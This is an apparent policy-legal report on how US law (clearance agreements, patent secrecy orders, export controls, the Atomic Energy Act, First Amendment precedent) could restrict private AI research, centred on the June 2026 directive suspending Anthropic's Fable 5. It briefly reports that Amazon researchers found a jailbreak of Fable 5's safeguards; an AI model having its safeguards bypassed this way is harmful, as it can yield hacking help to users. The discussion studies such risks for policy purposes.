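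Standard Form 312 does not require people to submit everything they write for approval. The separate agreement for sensitive compartmented information, which protects intelligence sources and methods, requires signers to submit writing that touches on those subjects before they show it to anyone not authorised to see it. A researcher who wants to read an NSA assessment may well have to sign this agreement. It also warns signers that leak investigators may ask them to take a polygraph test. The Defense Department's special access programs require people to consent to random polygraph tests.

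Two court cases show why such agreements can restrict speech that the government could not otherwise stop in advance. Victor Marchetti, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, had signed secrecy agreements and later planned to write about the agency. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld an order that he submit his writing for review, relying on his agreement and his former position of trust. But the court allowed the CIA to block only classified information that the government had not already made public. The CIA also had to decide promptly, and Marchetti could challenge its decision in court.

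In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court went further and ordered Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, to give up his profits from a book about the fall of South Vietnam. He had broken his promise to let the agency review the book before publication. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Three justices dissented, but under the ruling a signer can lose money for skipping the review even if the reviewers would have found nothing to remove.

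Marchetti and Snepp had both been intelligence officers, and a court might look more closely at restrictions on someone whose main job is commercial research. But the researcher would also have signed a secrecy agreement voluntarily in return for access to secrets, which was an important part of the courts' reasoning. A researcher would be unwise to publish first and count on a court treating them differently.

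A safety researcher might accept a clearance to learn what the NSA found out about the company's model. If the researcher later discovers a similar weakness in another model, perhaps while working at a university, publishing a paper on it could be difficult. If the clearance agreement requires review, the government has to see the paper first. Even if it doesn't, the researcher may struggle to prove that the idea came from the new work and not from the classified briefing. A colleague who never had access could publish the same discovery without either problem.

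Press coverage does not free the researcher to discuss classified information, because the rule that a leak does not declassify information also applies to contractors. The 2009 order excludes prepublication review from its ordinary procedure for challenging classification, so a researcher who disagrees with the reviewers must appeal another way.

A company can reduce these problems by clearing a small group to deal with the government and keeping its publishing researchers separate. This would also help the company show that the researchers' work was independent. But the people best able to fix a dangerous model may then not know what the government found.

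The obligations can also outlast the partnership that created them. In February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of AI, President Trump directed the government to stop working with Anthropic, which left the future of the nuclear tests unclear. Any employee who had signed a nondisclosure agreement to take part in the tests would still have had to honor it.

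## Which other laws can restrict private AI research?

In the US, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and export control law can restrict private research that officials have no power to classify. An AI company can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for patents. Export control law led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026, and it could also apply to training methods.

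### Secrecy orders on patents

The Patent Office screens new patent applications for subjects that the defense agencies consider sensitive, and lets interested agencies, such as the Defense Department or the Energy Department, inspect the applications it flags. If an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order. The agency doesn't have to specify how much damage disclosure would cause, as it would when classifying a document, and it doesn't matter who paid for the research.

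The order stops the office from publishing the application or granting the patent. It also bars the inventor from disclosing the invention to anyone who did not already know of it, unless the inventor gets permission. Some milder orders let the inventor share the work with American companies.

An order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can renew it each time it finds that the national interest requires it. In wartime or a declared national emergency, orders can continue without annual renewal. An inventor who objects must first petition the Patent Office to lift the order. If the office refuses, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Patent Office. The Act provides no court appeal against the order itself.

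Once the Patent Office has confirmed that an application would otherwise earn a patent, the inventor can claim compensation for losses caused by the secrecy order and for any government use of the invention. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on an amount, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Losses are hard to prove because the order kept the inventor from looking for customers.

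Just over 6,000 secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained. Most cover inventions that the government helped fund, but private inventors receive some too.

None of this affects a lab that keeps its methods as trade secrets, because the Patent Office has no application to screen. Labs also have commercial reasons not to file. The Patent Office normally publishes an application after 18 months, and a company would struggle to prove that a rival had copied a training method inside the rival's data center. An inventor working in the United States cannot avoid the Act by filing abroad first, because that requires a license or a six-month wait after filing at home.

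Labs that do seek patents take a small risk that a secrecy order will stop them from publishing. In 2017 Google applied for a patent on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a few weeks before its researchers published the idea. A secrecy order in those weeks could have blocked the paper.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

The best-known secrecy orders on private research were issued in April 1978 and concerned cryptography. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a device for encrypting computer data. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, had developed a voice scrambler for radios with three partners and no government money. Both received orders at the NSA's request and could be imprisoned for discussing their work.

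The inventors went to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested publicly. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later described the Davida order as a bureaucratic mistake. The government kept its legal power to issue such orders. The inventors prevailed largely because they objected publicly, which an inventor who strictly obeyed the order might have hesitated to do.

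Inman still wanted some control over academic cryptography. The American Council on Education convened a group of scholars and NSA representatives, which in 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse to make them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and argued that even voluntary restraints would harm research. Some researchers took part for a while, but the scheme fell out of use as the field grew. The administration's private requests in 2026 that AI companies pause work on the mathematics of encryption also depended on cooperation, though a handful of companies are easier to persuade than a whole academic field.

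The NSA's critics had already encountered the other power, export control. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings could break the export laws.

### When a conversation is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover information as well as goods. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. An engineer in San Francisco who emails such information to Toronto has exported it to Canada. Explaining it to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco is a "deemed export" to Canada, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident or has certain kinds of protected status.

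Whether an export needs a license depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient. Most unlisted technology can go to most countries without a license.

Two exclusions protect open science. The regulations do not cover published technology, which means technology made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as a journal article or a file that anyone can download. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. This second exclusion would usually cover a university study of how models learn, but not a frontier lab's data recipe, because the lab never intends to publish it.

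In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so the control never took practical effect. A year later, officials wanted to restrict an AI model but had no listed category to use.

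### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos 5 model with added safeguards, on June 9. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested the model with the government and received its approval, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The NSA had reportedly pressed for emergency export controls before Fable's release, after Anthropic gave Mythos to more organisations than officials had approved.

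On the morning of June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 1 p.m. they called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no details, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Protect Democracy later attributed the 90-minute deadline to the written directive, but by the source's account it had passed hours before the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., the time given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

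The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a license. Anthropic needed a license before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

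David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Her having read the report gives her view some weight, though Anthropic chose to show it to her. The government published no evidence of its own.

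Lutnick relaxed the controls on June 26, allowing selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that an annex to the new letter listed these organisations. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model, but Fable remained offline.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. The company also added a classifier that blocks more harmful requests but more often flags innocent ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the government needed to act within hours. But CAISI's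 view reached the public only through Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting it.

### Was the directive lawful?

The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

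Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found this framework "facially plausible". Model weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers are technology. If Fable writes instructions for building a hacking tool that the regulations control, those instructions are arguably information "necessary" to develop it, and sending them to a foreign user is an export. Under that argument, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers.

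Another argument for the government's side concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of this. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* also defended the speed of the action, arguing that officials who suspect a dangerous export should stop it first and settle the technical dispute later.

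The main objection is that using a model remotely does not export it. BIS took this view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's commentary on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would hardly be needed if Commerce already had that power.

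Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* added an argument based on the rule's text. A deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program. The rule leaves out object code, the form that computers run, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, answering a user's question shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. The essay also suggested that the exclusion for published software might protect Fable. That argument seems weaker, because the public could use Fable but could not obtain a copy.

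The letter was also much broader than its stated grounds. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. The emerging-technology section does mention telling a company directly that it needs a license, which helps the government's case. But the section applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

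The objections look stronger for ordinary use of a hosted model. The government has a much better case on the weights themselves, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic who worked directly with them would probably have needed a license under a valid order.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes software for litigators, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. It was building its products with Fable, and all its developers except its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, work from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported the company's claims that the directive exceeded the 2018 Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the main sanctions law) and the Administrative Procedure Act (the usual basis for challenging agency decisions). Legion also argued that no existing export category covers access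 to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

The administrative-procedure claim faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from that kind of review. Legion's better argument was that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion also cited the sanctions law's protection for "informational materials", but the letter did not rely on that law. Courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, so critics of the directive also had a constitutional argument.

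Legion asked for a preliminary injunction, but the government withdrew the directive a week after the suit began, and Legion voluntarily dismissed the case before any judge ruled on the dispute. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, written to support Protect Democracy's FOIA suit, Rothrock (2026) said that the government had never disclosed its criteria for suspending the models or restoring them. Rothrock also filed FOIA requests about the export limits in mid-June. The first agency to reply did so after 58 days, refusing to expedite the request.

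The legal question therefore remains open, and Commerce could send another letter at any time. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Mayer Brown suggested that BIS instead publish a temporary control defining the technical features that concern it, so that every developer could read the same rule.

### Could the same power cover training methods or test findings?

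The export rules apply more clearly to sharing training methods than to providing access to a hosted model. When an engineer explains a data recipe to a foreign colleague, the colleague learns the technology itself, so the government can call that a release without relying on a theory about distillation. An "is informed" letter from BIS can also cover unlisted technology, so BIS could require a lab to obtain a license before sharing a particular method with foreign staff, provided it could show a real risk of diversion or had properly identified the method as an emerging technology.

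Such a letter could seriously harm a lab. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model, and a control on methods might also shut out some of the people who train it.

But the letter would have large gaps as a way to keep a method secret. Export law would not stop American engineers from discussing the method among themselves or taking the idea to another American lab. The company could also publish the method, and the regulations would then no longer apply to it. Commerce could try to forbid publication, but courts would presume the ban unconstitutional as a prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before it appears.

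Whether the export regulations cover test findings depends on what the findings contain. A report with working code for breaking into a product could count as technology for developing hacking tools, which the regulations already control, although BIS has exempted the disclosure of vulnerabilities to the people who need to fix them. A test score or a danger threshold is different because nobody can build or operate anything with it. Jailbreak instructions fall between these cases. Commerce might call them information needed to use a controlled model, but the June directive named only the two models and did not restrict Amazon's report.

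A control on findings could also interrupt safety testing by allies. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the June directive made no exception for the institute. While the directive was in force, Anthropic would have needed a license to let the institute's foreign staff use the model again. If Commerce controlled detailed findings as well, the company might also need a license to send the institute a report.

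The public learned of the June letter quickly because Anthropic announced it, two popular products went offline and reporters obtained copies. No products would go offline because of a letter about a training method, so if the company kept quiet, its customers and competitors might never know that the government had sent one.

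## Could Congress make AI research secret from the moment it is created?

Congress could pass a law that makes some AI research secret automatically, as it did for nuclear weapons in 1946. The courts would probably strike down a broad version, because it would stop people from publishing their own ideas. A narrow version would have a better chance, but AI research is much harder to define narrowly than bomb design.

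A law making AI research secret from the moment it is created would fill a gap, because classification, secrecy orders and export controls would not reliably stop a lab from publishing its discovery of a much cheaper way to train a powerful model.

### How nuclear information becomes secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created the category of Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that officials have removed from the category. A physicist who works out a new bomb design at home has therefore created Restricted Data, even if no official knows the design exists. Lawyers call such information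 "born secret".

The Energy Department now decides what to remove from the Restricted Data category. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section that follows it, the department must keep this data under continuous review and release whatever it can "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the information mainly concerns the military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any dispute. The two departments can also move such information into the ordinary classification system, where it stays secret under different rules, and can later move weapon designs back into the Restricted Data category.

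Nuclear information is secret until officials find that it is safe to release, which reverses the burden in ordinary classification. The Act sets no deadline for that finding.

The penalties depend on what a person knew and intended. Under the U.S. Code, a life sentence requires proof that the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used that way faces up to ten years in prison. A lesser offense, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, covers current and former officials, contractors and licensees who knowingly disclose the data to an unauthorised person. It carries a maximum fine of $12,500, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone expected harm.

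The physicist who shows the design to a trusted friend might therefore commit no crime. An AI researcher who posts a paper online would be more likely to commit one under a similar law, because the researcher knows that foreign labs will read it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, the attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the Act. Prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are rare, according to Mark and Scher, partly because a public trial can expose more secrets. They cite Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent. Some of the documents contained Restricted Data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

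### When courts will block publication

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, and courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court ruled against such an order but described a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could stop publication of troopships' sailing dates or soldiers' locations.

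The Court returned to the question in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The justices ruled 6–3 for the newspapers but disagreed about the reasons. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, although Mark and Scher attribute its standard to the whole Court.

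Read literally, Stewart's test is very hard to meet. The harm must come directly from the publication rather than through a long chain of later events, it must come soon, and it must be impossible to undo. Because the test requires that the harm "surely" result, a serious possibility of harm is not enough.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one court has directly applied this test to born-secret information. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had no security clearance and had taken only five college courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he studied public sources, visited weapons plants and interviewed employees with the Energy Department's permission. He worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb.

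In March 1979 the editors sent the department a final draft for comment. Officials told them that it contained Restricted Data and asked them not to publish it. The editors refused, and on March 9 the government obtained a temporary court order blocking the article.

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, then stated in writing for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design in the article. Theodore Postol, who worked at an Energy Department laboratory, stated in writing for the magazine that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Morland and the editors could not see the most sensitive evidence, because they had refused clearances that would have limited what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they learned.

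Later that month, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted a longer injunction against publishing the technical parts of the article. He found that some of its key concepts were not public, and that even the public facts had taken skill to select and combine. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires a large industry and many scientists.

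Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. The Papers described events at least three years old, the government had shown little risk from them beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute forbade publishing them. He compared the bomb's technical details to wartime troop movements and held that the government had met Stewart's test. He also saw no reason why the public needed those details to debate nuclear policy.

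His main argument was that wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. This reasoning made the test easier to meet when the harm was serious but hardly immediate, as with helping some unnamed country build a bomb sooner. A government lawyer could likewise argue that if a possible AI disaster is large enough, a judge should accept weaker proof that it will happen.

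The injunction lasted about six months, but the secret came out anyway. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's statements in the case had confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have learned from public sources. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, which the government said it had declassified by mistake. Warren refused to lift the injunction, reasoning that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and the magazine appealed.

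Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described his own bomb design in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case because there was no longer a secret to protect. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in a bare order, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

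As a result, no appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret. Parker (2009) wrote in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classification. Other judges may find the opinion persuasive, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

### Which AI information counts as speech?

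The First Amendment applies only if the information is speech, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat algorithms and weights differently. People write training algorithms in programming languages that others can read, and they teach and debate these algorithms. Nobody uses a model's individual weights to explain an idea to someone else.

This view draws on two cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its source code. The government treated encryption software as a munition and required a license. A trial court ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and a federal appeals court did so in 1999. Mark and Scher read the appeals court's decision as protecting source code that researchers used to communicate, but not object code, which only instructs a machine. They think weights are more like object code.

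The other case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. A different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in controlling it.

These cases provide weaker support than they first appear to. The *Bernstein* appeals court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before a rehearing took place. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher also list later cases in which courts upheld controls on code, including files for making untraceable guns, usually because the rules targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed. The government would find that argument harder to make about AI research papers, because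 it would be worried about what readers learn from them.

The line between algorithms and weights is not always clear. If Bernstein won because he used code to communicate with other researchers, a scientist who publishes a small model's weights so that others can check an experiment has a similar claim. A data recipe, which Mark and Scher do not discuss separately, may be easier to defend as speech than an algorithm, because it can be written in ordinary English ("Add the computer code late in training") and its defense does not depend on treating code as speech.

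Mark and Scher also suggest that commercial research might receive less protection than academic research, but that seems doubtful for published papers. Courts give less protection to advertising, but a paper explaining an algorithm is not an advertisement just because a company paid for the work.

### Applying the test to algorithms, weights and findings

A training algorithm would be the hardest of the three for the government to suppress. Suppose a lab wants to publish a method that cuts the computing power needed to train a model by two-thirds. A hostile group would still need chips, data, engineers and probably months of work to produce a dangerous model, and would then have to use it. The harm would therefore be neither direct nor immediate, although nobody could withdraw the idea after publication.

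Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that a court would want hard evidence, and that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power as the atomic bomb had. The 2026 cyber tests gave the government more evidence, but they concern finished models and do not show that publishing a particular training method would cause an attack.

The government has a better case for blocking the release of weights. If weights are not speech, it doesn't have to meet Stewart's test. If they are, it could still argue that a model with a proven ability to break into hospital networks is dangerous as soon as anyone can download it, and that nobody can recall the copies. The harm would depend on criminals choosing to use the model, so a judge would have to decide whether the harm was direct enough.

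For a report of a dangerous capability, the answer depends on how much detail the report gives. A statement that a model can break into a common type of router warns the router's owners and gives attackers little they can use. Step-by-step instructions for the attack, published before anyone has fixed the flaw, are much closer to a troopship's sailing date. But most of the danger passes once owners install a fix, so a court could limit its order to a few weeks. It could also follow Warren and block only the technical parts, so that the researcher could still publish the warning.

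### Punishment instead of an injunction

Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint" when the government enforced it, and therefore presumptively unconstitutional. Congress might try to avoid that presumption by relying on prosecution after publication. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), which Mark and Scher quote, the Supreme Court defined prior restraints as administrative and judicial orders forbidding speech before it takes place. A purely criminal law might fall outside that definition.

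Judges would probably then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction. This test is still demanding, but it does not require the danger to be immediate. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher cite the case to support licensing model releases, but it would also help the government defend a criminal law against publishing research, whose threat of ten years in prison could suppress a paper as effectively as an injunction.

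Congress could instead require researchers to get permission before publishing. Courts expect a licensing system for speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and they require the government to justify each refusal. A system copied from the Atomic Energy Act's removal procedure would not meet these requirements, because officials could delay a decision on a paper indefinitely.

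### Why a new law would be necessary

The president could not create the category alone, according to Mark and Scher. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Restricting AI research would surely qualify. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but that law is meant to secure supplies for national defense, so it is a poor basis for keeping research from the public.

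Congress would also have to decide how an agency could update the definition of restricted research. Ordinary rulemaking can include two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with a period of public comment between them. Mark and Scher calculate that approval to collect information from AI labs can take up to 208 days. They want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this process, because a definition could be out of date before it took effect. But exempting regulators from public comment would remove outside researchers' main opportunity to point out that a definition was too broad.

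### Proposals to restrict AI research

The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction. Aaron Scher, who works there, also wrote the legal analysis with Alex Mark. Scher and Mark call research classification a sound policy, which makes their account of the legal obstacles to it more credible.

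In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. They argue that this limit would not stay effective without controls on research, citing an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a permitted training run could match one that would need 27 times as much computing today.

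Article VIII of the draft would therefore restrict research on:

- training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the computing it needs;
- ways to train models outside monitored facilities or to evade the limits on computing;
- advances in making AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

An international technical body would classify this work as either controlled, meaning that governments would monitor it, or prohibited. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it. Article IX would require each country to set penalties and to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

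Scher and colleagues cite Restricted Data as a precedent, but the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act restrict only what people can disclose. Article VIII of their proposed treaty would ban some research even if the researchers told nobody. Signing the treaty would not remove the American constitutional problem, because a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

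Enforcement would also be difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI review of companies' code and official review of papers before publication. It cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Inspectors could not reliably find every group of chips that small. Other ideas must be tested in large experiments, which are easier to detect.

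Scher expects a ban to cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, largely because most people and companies obey the law, but calls the estimate speculative. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The paper deliberately leaves open which research to restrict, so it does not solve the problem of defining that research.

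### Can AI research be defined as narrowly as bomb design?

Automatic secrecy is most useful when knowledge can spread before officials act. If a lab discovers a method that would let a small group train a dangerous model and publishes it the same week, officials who have to learn about the method before restricting it will be too late to stop its release.

There is some historical support for withholding even a single result. Early in the Second World War, physicists outside Germany chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Mark and Scher, drawing on a history of classification, recount that German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But the physicists outside Germany kept their result secret voluntarily, and they knew what the measurement was for.

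A physicist can usually tell whether a calculation concerns a nuclear weapon, and weapon designs have few other uses. Even so, Congress drew the 1946 category so broadly that it had to loosen the rules in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry.

The boundaries are much less clear in AI. Article VIII would permit research on medical diagnosis as long as it did not advance general abilities. Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train its scan-reading model with a tenth of the data, and the method also works on language models. The team's permitted research would then have led to a restricted result. Under a born-secret law, the discovery would have become secret before anyone knew that it worked on language models. Some methods behave differently at large scale, so the team might learn this only after it had published the method and a frontier lab had tried it.

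A court might find such a law too vague to enforce. Warren held that the Atomic Energy Act was clear enough as applied to a bomb design, but to apply a phrase such as "significantly increase model capabilities," researchers would have to predict the effect of their work. Under the draft treaty, they could ask the technical body whether their work was restricted. That would help people who wanted to comply, but secrecy would again depend on an official's decision, which a born-secret law is supposed to make unnecessary.

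The physical differences between bombs and AI support arguments both for and against such secrecy. Someone with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. A good AI idea may need only a few chips to develop, so publishing it could do more harm. But many more people can discover such an idea independently. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the leading AI conferences at about 70,000. An American law also would not stop a lab in another country from publishing the idea.

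Congress would have a better chance in court if it defined the category by a specific harm instead of by progress in AI. The law could cover working instructions for making a biological weapon or for attacking essential computer systems through unfixed flaws. That category is closer to bomb design in precision, and the harm is closer to the kind the Supreme Court has accepted as a reason to block publication. The law would also need a deadline for official decisions and a quick route to a judge. It would cover some detailed test findings but very few training methods, so it would not slow AI progress the way the treaty's drafters want.

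## What harm can publishing this information do?

An official who wants to keep a test result secret needs to explain how publishing it would cause damage. Publication does the most harm when it gives people working instructions they could not have produced on their own, before potential victims can protect themselves. A detailed method for making a biological weapon meets both conditions, as does a working attack on an unpatched flaw in widely used software, but most headline test scores meet neither.

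### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type he described is the data hazard, which comes from specific, usable detail such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Another is the idea hazard, which comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the detail. A third is the attention hazard, which can arise when a publication points people towards something they could already have found, as when an official singles out one public paper as dangerous.

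Researchers can often publish an idea while withholding the data. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing a drug-design model to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. They published an account of the experiment but not the list of molecules. Other chemists learned from it that the danger was real. Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment learned this too, but would still have had to build the system and make the chemicals.

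In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe considered whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the information anyway or cannot use it. Defenders gain a lot if they can find an effective fix and deliver it to everyone who needs it. Software security has a tradition of disclosure partly because a company can send one patch to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same practice suits AI research, because some misuse exploits weaknesses that are much harder to fix, such as people's readiness to trust a familiar voice.

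### Biological and chemical weapons

Biology is the clearest case of a weakness that nobody can patch quickly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, wrote that biological weapons appear "much easier to weaponize than to defend against". This was their judgment rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because an attacker needs one agent that works, while defenders have to detect the outbreak and develop, manufacture and distribute a treatment or vaccine.

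Knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it eventually killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin. But its earlier attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, in the early 1990s, caused no known deaths, in large part because the work required practical laboratory skill. Detailed help with a step where novices usually fail is therefore probably more dangerous than a list of textbook facts.

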